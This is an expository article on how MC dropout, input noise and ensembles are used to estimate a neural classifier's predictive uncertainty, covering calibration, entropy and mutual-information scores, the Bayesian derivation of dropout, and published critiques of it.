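# Input noise and dropout as estimates of a classifier's predictive uncertainty

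## What softmax confidence leaves out, and how repeated noisy passes are scored

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. For each new input, the network outputs a probability for every class, and users often read the largest of these as the network's confidence. Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in a prediction from all causes, but the largest probability reflects only some of them.

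One family of methods tries to estimate the uncertainty that softmax confidence leaves out by disturbing the classifier or its input at random, running it many times on the same example and measuring how much the outputs vary. The disturbance may switch off some of the network's internal units (dropout), change its weights, or add noise to the input. Dropout began as a training technique to reduce overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that leaving dropout on after training yields an estimate of uncertainty. This is appealing because anyone with a network trained with dropout can get the estimate without training another.

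### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.66 in this example.

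Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the exponential amplifies those differences quickly. Doubling the three logits raises the confidence to 0.86, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 0.9999. Softmax doesn't measure whether the input resembles anything in the training set, so a large gap between logits produces a high probability whatever caused it.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the problem with a sketch of a two-class classifier whose input is a single number. All the training data lie in a strip in the middle of the axis, and a fitted curve gives the score for each input. The curve continues to the right of the strip, and at a point x*, far from any training example, it is so high that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. A shaded band around the curve shows other values that the function might take. Passing the whole band through the softmax, instead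 of the single curve, gives a range of probabilities at x*, which better reflects what the data support there.

That drawing shows an idealised case, but a theorem supports it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks almost always give high confidence far from their training data. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's function is made of flat pieces.) *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) restates a lemma that helps explain why. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays within one flat piece, where the network is a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant). From there on, the logits change linearly with the factor,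 the gap between the top class and the rest widens without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem shows that softmax confidence has no built-in tendency to fall as inputs become strange, but the confidence on a blurred or noisy picture still has to be measured.

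### Two sources of doubt

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the part of predictive uncertainty that comes from ambiguous or noisy inputs and labels. If a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, even a classifier trained on a million digits should split its probability between the two, because the ambiguity is in the image. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use a coin toss as the limiting case, where the best possible prediction is fifty-fifty no matter how many tosses have been recorded.

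Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the right weights. Where training examples are sparse, many settings of the weights fit the training set about equally well but disagree about a new input. More training data could reduce this uncertainty by ruling out some of those settings.

A single network run once outputs one set of probabilities, which cannot express model uncertainty. As *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) observes, such a predictor has zero model uncertainty by construction, because its probabilities are assumed to be exactly right. An output of 0.5 might therefore come from an ambiguous input that is well covered by the training data, or from an input that the training data barely cover.

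The boundary between data uncertainty and gaps in knowledge is partly a choice. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) stresses that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variation can fall on either side depending on the class of models and the features. Suppose a coarse scanner makes some 1s and 7s indistinguishable. The resulting doubt is data uncertainty to someone who has only those scans, but someone who can buy a better scanner might reasonably call it a gap in knowledge.

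### Calibration and its summary number

A separate question is whether the stated probabilities match the facts. A classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p turns out to be right: of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

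ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins of width 0.1.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

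The ECE is 0.09. If all 100 predictions are put in a single bin, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.76, so the ECE drops to 0.05. No prediction has changed, but the underconfident group now cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity to bins as the measure's known weakness. An ECE should therefore be reported with the number of bins used.

A low ECE can also be worthless. On a task with two equally common classes, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything is right half the time and has an ECE of zero. (The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, does mark such a classifier down.)

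In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that typical networks had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 4% and 10% on most of their datasets, using 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older, less accurate five-layer network. They attribute the miscalibration to the training objective, because once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training still lowers the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, whether or not accuracy on new data rises to match.

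They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. This softens or sharpens every output without changing which class comes top, so accuracy stays the same. It cut the 16.5% to 1.3%. But one constant for all inputs cannot pick out the unfamiliar ones, and Gillis and Trappenberg say such corrections improve calibration only on data like the data used to fit them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reviews earlier experiments and reports that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when the test data drift away from the training data.

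### The recipe that the methods share

The methods based on repeated noisy runs follow the same four steps.

1. Choose a random disturbance and its size: which share of units to drop, how much noise to put on the weights, or how much to put on the input.
2. Run the classifier T times on the same input, with a fresh draw of the disturbance each time. Each run is a stochastic pass, and it yields a full set of class probabilities.
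3. Average the T sets of probabilities, class by class.
4. Compute a score from the average, or from the average together with the separate passes.

A deep ensemble fits the same template, with several networks trained separately from different random starts in place of the T passes.

The result of step 3 depends on whether one averages probabilities or logits. Suppose one pass gives a class 0.99 and another gives it 0.50. The average probability is 0.745. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives about 0.91, because the extreme pass has a very large logit that raises the mean. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the choice changes both confidence and calibration. The formulas below all assume averaged probabilities.

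This method takes T passes instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass. The total computation still grows with T, and Smith and Gal limited themselves to 20 passes in their largest experiment.

### The scores

Write pₜ(c) for the probability that pass t gives to class c, and q(c) for the average over the T passes:

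q(c) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)

The simplest score is the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction, max q(c). It ranges from 1/C to 1, where C is the number of classes.

Predictive entropy takes in the whole averaged distribution instead of its peak:

H(q) = −Σ q(c) log q(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log C, where C is the number of classes, when the probability is evenly spread. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, which gives a number 1.44 times as large for the same distribution. For example, two classes at 0.5 each give 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

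Papers define the variation ratio in two ways, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) defines it as 1 − max q(c), which is 1 minus the softmax confidence. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) describes it as dispersion around the class that the model predicts most often, which suggests 1 minus the share of passes that predict the most common class. If every pass gives a probability of 0.6 to the same class and 0.4 to the other, the first definition gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, because all passes predict the same class.

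The remaining two scores need the separate passes as well as their average. Softmax variance is the spread of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over classes:

V = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − q(c))²

Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

I = H(q) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Mutual information, I, is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(q), minus the average entropy of the individual passes. The average entropy measures the uncertainty within individual passes, so I measures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between them. It is zero if every pass gives the same probabilities, and it always lies between zero and H(q). Under the standard reading, predictive entropy H(q) measures total uncertainty, average entropy measures data uncertainty, and mutual information measures model uncertainty.

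Two inputs to a two-class classifier show how the scores can differ. For the first input, every pass gives each class a probability of 0.5. For the second, half the passes give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases.

| Score | Every pass gives 0.5 | Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
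| Variation ratio, 1 − max q(c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the passes (nats) | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.637 |
| Softmax variance | 0 | 0.240 |

A score computed from the average alone can't distinguish the two inputs. On the standard interpretation, the first input has even odds of belonging to either class, while equally plausible versions of the network almost completely disagree about the second.

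### Which score for which job

When a system rejects its least certain inputs and hands them to a person, the cause of the uncertainty hardly matters, because an ambiguous digit and an unfamiliar one are both likely to be misclassified. The natural choice of score is the confidence of the softmax output averaged over the noisy passes, or its predictive entropy. One can set the rejection threshold by measuring how accuracy on the accepted inputs rises as the system rejects more inputs.

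Any stated probability should come from the averaged class probabilities, after a calibration check, because an entropy of 0.4 nats or a mutual information of 0.1 is not a probability.

Mutual information and softmax variance should be more useful than predictive entropy for spotting unfamiliar inputs, because entropy is also high for familiar but ambiguous ones. Smith and Gal tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by blending pairs of images in two ways. Blending the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, produces in-between shapes that still look like digits. Blending the raw pixels produces two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training set. Entropy rose along both paths between images, but mutual information stayed roughly flat along the autoencoder path and peaked along the pixel path. The same contrast held at the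 midpoints of 3,000 random pairs.

They then used the scores to detect adversarial examples among photographs of cats and dogs. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to make the classifier err. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unaltered one; guessing would give 0.5. Against one iterative attack at its weaker setting, mutual information over dropout passes scored 0.728 and predictive entropy scored 0.071. The entropy result is far below 0.5 because the attack raises the probability of a wrong class, which lowers the entropy, so the classifier usually appeared more certain about the altered images than the unaltered ones. Mutual information did not do well against every attack, scoring 0.557 against a simpler one-step attack, only slightly better than guessing.

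No choice of score can detect an error when the passes agree confidently on a wrong answer. Predictive entropy is then low, and mutual information cannot exceed it. Smith and Gal found regions, which they call holes, where a dropout network assigned high probability to a digit although the image was nonsense.

Later evidence casts doubt on the standard reading, in which mutual information should best detect unfamiliar inputs and the average entropy of the passes measures data uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained image classifiers of four sizes with three classes held back, then tested which score best distinguished images of the missing classes. As they varied network size, average entropy often did better than mutual information. Someone who needs to detect unfamiliar inputs should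 probably compute both, along with plain softmax confidence, and compare them on the kind of unfamiliar examples they expect.

### Softmax variance as a stand-in for mutual information

Many papers use softmax variance simply because it is easy to compute. Smith and Gal offer a reason why it works, which is that it approximates mutual information up to a constant factor. Mutual information is the sum over classes of the average of pₜ(c) log pₜ(c) minus q(c) log q(c). Replacing log p with p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around 1, turns p log p into p² − p. The linear terms cancel because q(c) is the average of pₜ(c). This leaves the average of pₜ(c)² minus q(c)², summed over classes, which is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes, C.

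In the two-class example this gives 2 × 0.240 = 0.48, against a true value of 0.637. That is close enough to explain why the two scores often rank inputs alike. The approximation is bad for small probabilities, though, because log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, while p − 1 only falls to −1. Suppose the passes alternate between 0.51 and 0.49 on one input, and between 1.00 and 0.98 on another. Softmax variance is 0.0001 for both. Mutual information is 0.0002 nats for the first and 0.0070 for the second, about 35 times as much. Rankings by variance and by mutual information can therefore differ most among inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence.

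Variance gives another way to split the total uncertainty. For a single class, q(1 − q) equals the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) plus the variance of pₜ. For the disagreeing passes, this gives 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this class-by-class version, arguing that mutual information lacks several properties a measure of ignorance should have.

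### When mutual information measures model uncertainty

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) describes properties that mutual information lacks as a measure of model uncertainty. Suppose nothing is known about a two-class input, so the true probability of class 1 is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, although model uncertainty might be expected to be at its maximum, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as data uncertainty. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, with each equally likely, even though someone who knows that the answer is clear-cut is not completely ignorant. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

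Their experiments support the same conclusion, though less decisively. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply while the mutual information of their ten-network ensembles stayed low and nearly constant. The measure could still be right here, because shrinking an image destroys information, so the extra doubt may belong under data uncertainty, and average entropy did rise. The results with smaller training sets are harder to reconcile with the measure. In three cases out of four, the supposed data uncertainty started high and fell as training examples were added, although the images were no more or less ambiguous than before.

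The number of passes, T, limits how large mutual information can be for a given average prediction. Suppose that, on a two-class input, four of five passes give class 1 a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average is 0.98 and the predictive entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is average entropy and 0.033 is mutual information. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, this is the most mutual information five passes with that average can give. With 50 passes, the average is also 0.98 if one pass gives class 1 a probability of 0 and the rest give it 1, but then the whole 0.098 is mutual information. So when predictions are confident and passes are few, the arithmetic alone makes mutual information (the model part) smaller than average entropy (the data part). They also show that when mutual information is at its maximum for a given average, average entropy is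 at most log(2)/T, which is 0.139 nats for five passes and 0.014 for fifty, though for more than two classes their account of this maximum rests partly on a conjecture. Estimates of mutual information from few passes are also too low on average, so it is a mistake to compare one method's mutual information at T = 5 with another's at T = 50.

The most important condition is that the disturbance reflects a probability distribution over the weights, which expresses what the training data leave uncertain about them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information "a fundamentally Bayesian object" because it presupposes this distribution. Mutual information is then the expected drop in uncertainty about the label if the true weights were revealed. The formula can be applied to any collection of passes, but without such a distribution the result has a different meaning.

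With input noise, mutual information measures how much the predicted label depends on the noise draw, and so how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the input. Suppose a classifier's weights are known to be exactly right, and an input lies close to the boundary between two classes. Noise pushes the input to one side or the other, so half the passes give one class a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. The mutual information is then 0.637 nats, even though there is no uncertainty about the weights. This sensitivity can be useful to know, but more training data won't necessarily reduce it.

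Dropout is a harder case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the fluctuation of predictions under dropout as a clear indicator of epistemic uncertainty. That holds to the extent that randomly thinned networks resemble the range of networks that the training data allow, which Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is meant to establish. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) sets a checkable requirement that, among inputs a model treats alike, the spread of its predicted probabilities should match the spread of the true ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the last step of the standard reading, which takes mutual information to be the uncertainty that more data would remove. It argues that even with a proper distribution over the unknowns, part of the mutual information may remain after any amount of further data of the same sort.

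The user also chooses the size of the disturbance. With no disturbance, mutual information is zero for every input, however unusual. Changing the dropout rate or the noise level at test time changes the score, even though the weights and training data stay the same. A value of 0.2 nats therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what was disturbed, by how much, and over how many passes.

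## Running dropout at test time

During training, each unit in a dropout layer outputs zero with probability r, the dropout rate, independently of the others. The pattern of zeros is called a mask. The software draws a new mask for every training example on every pass, and uses it to compute both the loss of the thinned network and the weight updates. Most software also multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − r), so that the next layer receives the same total on average as it would without dropout. Because a mask may remove any unit, training penalises weights that make the prediction depend on only a few units, which is one explanation of why dropout reduces overfitting.

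Standard dropout draws masks only during training. At test time, the network runs once per input with every unit present and every weight set to its average over the masks. MC dropout also draws masks at test time, runs the network T times per input and averages the class probabilities.

### One averaged network or many thinned ones

The same weights can give quite different confidence with dropout off and with dropout on at test time. Suppose two hidden units contribute +4 and −2 to the gap between the logits of two classes, and the dropout rate is 0.5. With dropout off, the gap is 2, which the softmax turns into a confidence of 0.88. With dropout on, there are four equally likely masks, and each doubles the contributions it keeps.

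| Units kept | Logit gap | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |
| First only | 8 | 1.00 |
| Second only | −4 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

The average gap is still 2, but the average probability is only 0.62. The mutual information is 0.44 nats, because the thinned networks disagree about the class. In a deeper network, even the average logits can differ from those of the standard pass, because the mask's effect passes through more non-linear layers.

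Gal and Ghahramani note that averaging over masks was already known as model averaging, and that Srivastava and colleagues had argued from experiments that a single pass with averaged weights approximates it. In Gal and Ghahramani's regression tests, averaging over many passes gave a lower error than the single pass. Their main contribution was a theoretical reason for treating the passes as samples from a distribution over weights.

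### From masks to a distribution over weights

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts from a prior P(W), which states how plausible each setting of the weights W is before any data. The training data turn it into a posterior, P(W | data), and the prediction for an input x averages over that posterior:

p(c | x, data) = ∫ p(c | x, W) P(W | data) dW

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution Q(W) and adjusts Q to be as close to the posterior as possible. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

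Dropout supplies a particular Q. Write M for a layer's learned weight matrix and z for the mask on the units that feed into it. The weights in use on one pass are then

W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise.

A zero in the mask wipes out a whole column of M, which holds all the weights leaving the dropped unit. Drawing a mask therefore amounts to drawing a weight matrix from Q, and M is what training can adjust. (These formulas leave out the rescaling by 1/(1 − r), which M can absorb.)

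Making Q close to the posterior means minimising

−Σₙ ∫ Q(W) log p(yₙ | xₙ, W) dW + KL(Q ‖ P)

where the sum runs over the N training examples. The first term rewards weights that predict the labels yₙ, and the second keeps Q near the prior. Gal and Ghahramani simplify each in turn.

1. They estimate each integral with a single draw of W. For a classifier this gives −log p(yₙ | xₙ, Wₙ), the usual classification loss for one example under one fresh mask.
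2. They take the prior on each weight to be a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/ℓ. The KL term is then approximately (1 − r)ℓ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, plus a similar term for the biases and a constant.
3. They divide everything by N.

The result is the average loss under dropout plus λ times the sum of squared weights, with

λ = (1 − r)ℓ² / (2N)

This is ordinary dropout training with weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. On this account, training a network that way already fits an approximate posterior, and MC dropout only has to sample from it.

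The formula for λ also gives the prior that a training run implies, though few people choose weight decay with that prior in mind. With 60,000 examples, a dropout rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, ℓ² is 24 and the prior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.20. With ten times as many examples and the same λ, the standard deviation is about 0.065.

### What the derivation assumes

Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout as equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of probability distributions over functions. They add in their appendix that one can skip the Gaussian process and read the same result as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network. The algebra is the same for both readings and depends on several conditions.

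The main difficulty in deriving dropout as variational inference is that a distribution made of isolated points has an infinite KL divergence from a smooth prior. The derivation avoids this by treating each point as a very narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of around 10⁻³³, so small that a computer would in effect round the noise to zero. It then approximates the KL term for networks with many hidden units and weights that look randomly distributed. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) points out that, strictly speaking, the dropout objective isn't the bound that variational inference is supposed to optimise.

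The derivation also requires dropout before every layer of weights, and weight decay proportional to the share of units kept. A layer without dropout uses the same weight estimates on every pass, so the variation between passes doesn't reflect uncertainty about that layer's weights.

Even when all this holds, the spread depends on the type of unit. Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond the last measurement. Standard dropout gave a confident and clearly wrong value. MC dropout was also wrong, but its spread was larger than it was near the data. With ReLU units the spread kept increasing with distance from the data, whereas with tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded. This difference comes from the prior that each type of unit implies, since the measurements don't determine how fast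 uncertainty should grow far from the data.

### Choosing the dropout rate

No single dropout rate is right for every network. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.1 or 0.2 for the carbon dioxide networks, which had 1,024 units per layer, and 0.5 for a digit classifier. For networks of only 50 units, they used 0.05 and 0.005. They report that rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty once their tanh networks had converged, although the lower rate gave a smaller spread early in training.

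Many users pick the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a grid of dropout rates and weight decays, found that accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and settled on 12.5%. Weight decay mattered only slightly. But accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it is a poor guide to whether the spread is the right size. The average log probability of the correct class on held-out data is a better criterion because it drops sharply when the classifier is confidently wrong.

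A grid search takes a lot of compute when every layer has its own dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the all-or-nothing mask with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the rates along with the weights. On MNIST it matched the 98.6% accuracy of hand-tuned dropout without the search. The learned rates in later layers rose as the network got larger, which bears on a theoretical objection discussed below.

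### Where to put the dropout layers

Practitioners have mostly not followed the advice to put dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani themselves applied it only before the last fully connected layer of their digit classifier, the usual place in image networks at the time. They report in their appendix that standard dropout after convolutions (layers that scan an image with small filters) had given poor results on some networks, and that MC dropout in every layer did much better on some of them. This is a reason to try dropout in more layers when the passes will be averaged, though it doesn't show that using it in more layers is always better.

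Leaving the inputs intact seems the better default, although the derivation, taken literally, requires dropping them because they feed the first layer of weights. Foong and colleagues prove that a network of any depth with dropout on its inputs cannot be nearly certain about two examples while giving them very different predictions. Some masks delete exactly the inputs in which the two examples differ, and the network must then give both the same answer. *Concrete Dropout* gives further evidence, since the learned dropout rate for the first layer goes to zero once there are enough training examples.

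### How many passes, and what they cost

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots, but they say that far fewer give a reasonable estimate and show an example with 10. They used 100 for the digit classifier.

The error of an average over T passes is roughly the standard deviation between passes divided by √T. In the two-unit example above, the probability of class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.40 across masks, so the error of its average is about 0.13 with 10 passes, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. That example is close to the worst case, because a probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. When the passes nearly agree, ten may be enough. A simple way to check whether T is large enough is to repeat the procedure with different random masks and count how many accept-or-reject decisions change.

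Gal and Ghahramani point out that a variational method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters. MC dropout adds none, but it requires multiple forward passes, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes may have to run one after another on limited hardware. Using dropout only in the last layer can reduce the computation, because everything before that layer gives the same output on every pass, so the program can compute that part once and repeat only the end.

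### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, these layers compute the mean and variance of the output from the current batch. In evaluation mode, they use running averages saved during training.

Deep learning libraries often have one switch that puts the whole network in training mode. This turns dropout on, but it also makes batch normalisation use the statistics of the current batch, so each prediction depends on the other images in the batch, and it usually overwrites the saved averages. The spread between passes then mixes the effect of the masks with the effect of the batch. The passes are often run together as a batch of T copies of one image, in which case batch normalisation uses the statistics of those copies, which are very different from those of a normal batch.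 The safe procedure is to put the network in evaluation mode and then switch on only the dropout layers.

If a dropout layer comes before a batch normalisation layer, the averages saved during training describe outputs with dropout on. MC dropout reproduces those conditions at test time, but standard dropout makes its single pass without masks, which lowers the variance reaching the normalisation layer. A difference between their results can therefore come from this mismatch as well as from the benefit of averaging.

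### Adding dropout to a finished network

Many existing networks were trained without dropout. Loquercio and colleagues proposed inserting dropout layers into such networks only at test time. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) compares this "injected" dropout with dropout that is also used in training. It covers only regression, where the output is a number and its variance across passes measures uncertainty.

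Injection runs into a squeeze. Training has never prepared the network for missing units, so its error can climb quickly as the rate goes up. At a very low rate the predictions stay accurate, but the passes barely differ and the variance is far too small. To get round this, Ledda and colleagues keep the rate low and multiply the variance by a constant

C = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² / σₙ²

where, for N validation examples, yₙ is the true value, ŷₙ the average prediction and σₙ² the variance across passes. If the squared errors are typically a hundred times the variance, C is about 100. They choose the rate that gives the best log-likelihood after this rescaling.

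On eight small regression datasets, with a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, injected dropout was on average more accurate than dropout in training. This is limited evidence for injected dropout, because the networks were so small that training with dropout made them underfit, as the paper acknowledges. A more informative test used a convolutional network that counts people in video frames. Its error rose sharply at the rates used for the small networks, so Ledda and colleagues had to use only rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, about 60% of passes drop nothing in a layer of 512 units.

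Rescaling greatly improved the log-likelihood on the crowd images but left calibration poor in most cases. The miscalibration area, which averages the gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals, was above 0.3 out of a maximum of 0.5. A second adjustment of C brought the intervals much closer to their stated coverage and reduced the log-likelihood only slightly. The uncertainty maps also helped find errors, since isolated patches with low predicted density and high uncertainty were often false detections of people.

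Ledda and colleagues leave classification and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to future work. Their method does not extend automatically to classifiers. A variance can be multiplied by 100, but class probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and applying a temperature to the average prediction changes its confidence without creating disagreement between passes. Dropout injected into a classifier is therefore an untested measure of uncertainty until it has been shown to predict errors on held-out data. Batch normalisation also complicates this, because its saved averages come from training without dropout masks.

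### Spread that does not shrink with more data

Model uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the uncertainty estimated by dropout with a fixed rate does not always fall. The best weights for a dataset are also the best weights for a thousand copies of it, because training minimises an average loss and copying the dataset doesn't change the average. The dropout rate is the same too, so the passes have exactly the same spread.

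The spread of dropout's predictions can stay the same however much data the network is trained on, as a network with one weight shows. Suppose dropout keeps or removes the weight with equal probability, and least squares fits it to a list of numbers whose average is 10. The network predicts 0 when the weight is removed, whatever the weight's value, so the best value is 10. Half the passes then predict 10 and half predict 0, which gives a standard deviation of 5 whether the list has ten numbers or a million. If the noise in the numbers has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is flat, the true posterior for the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 after ten numbers and 0.001 after a million.

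Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma about copies is "somewhat contrived". The lemma matters for their subject, reinforcement learning, because an agent that can't tell whether it has made one observation or a thousand has no good way to decide what to explore next.

The argument holds weight decay fixed. Foong and colleagues note that a fixed prior requires weight decay to decrease as the dataset grows, which follows from the formula for λ above. This is a fair objection to the lemma, but it doesn't apply to the one-weight network, which has no weight decay and still has a spread of 5.

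Learning the dropout rate is a better answer. The one-weight network fits the data best at a rate of zero, so a method that can change the rate will lower it as data accumulate. *Concrete Dropout* found a similar pattern on MNIST with a network of three hidden layers. As the training set grew, the learned rates went to zero in the first two layers but changed much less in the third hidden layer and the output layer. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation as data accumulate, but they still object that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how far it stays from exact Bayesian inference.

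Whether the spread reflects the number of training examples is a separate question from whether it reflects their location. Foong and colleagues prove that, at any fixed dropout rate strictly between zero and one, a network with two hidden layers can have small variance at some inputs and large variance at others. The spread may therefore still rank familiar inputs below unfamiliar ones. Osband's objection matters less to a user who only needs that ranking than to one who wants to know whether collecting more data would help.

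### An approximate posterior far from the true one

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) criticise the distribution that dropout samples from. In their version, each of P weights has its own mask and is either kept at its learned value or set to zero, so the network has at most 2^P possible settings. Dropout spreads its probability over these separate points even if the posterior has one broad peak. In the one-weight network, the only possible values are 10 and 0, so if the true value is 10.2, no pass will use it.

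They check this on a curve built from ten weighted bumps, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout yields 1,024 possible curves, none of which is the true one, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite. Normal approximations like those used in other variational methods have divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2.

The infinite value is less damning than it sounds, because any finite collection of weight settings gets it, including a deep ensemble, however good its predictions. A normal distribution also gives probability zero to any exact setting of the weights, but it gives some probability to the region around that setting. For nearly every purpose, the distribution over predictions is what matters, as Foong and colleagues observe, so a strange distribution over weights might still work reasonably well.

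Le Folgoc and colleagues' second point is harder to answer. They suggest reading dropout as a different Bayesian model, whose prior makes each weight either present or absent. On that reading, MC dropout still draws its masks from the prior after training. Training finds one set of weights that works well with random masks, but it doesn't learn which masks the data support. Learning the dropout rates partly fixes this, because the data then determine how often zeros occur overall, but whether one unit is dropped still can't depend on whether another is.

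### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

When the training data form two separate clusters, a sensible method should assign more uncertainty to the gap between them than to the inside of either one. Foong and colleagues prove that MC dropout cannot do this in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs.

With the first layer fixed, the output variance can't have a hump between two clusters. It is a sum over hidden units, and each unit adds the variance of its outgoing weight times the square of its activation. The square of a ReLU activation is flat up to some point and then curves upwards, so a sum of such curves can't have a hump in the middle. If the variance is 0.01 at one cluster and 0.02 at the other, it is at most 0.02 anywhere on the line between them.

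The result on variance mentioned earlier implies that two hidden layers remove the restriction in principle, but in practice training doesn't find the good solutions. Foong and colleagues measured uncertainty at 300 points on a line through two clusters of data and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Between the clusters, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. They also tested the other common variational method, which gives each weight its own normal distribution, and it failed in much the same way.

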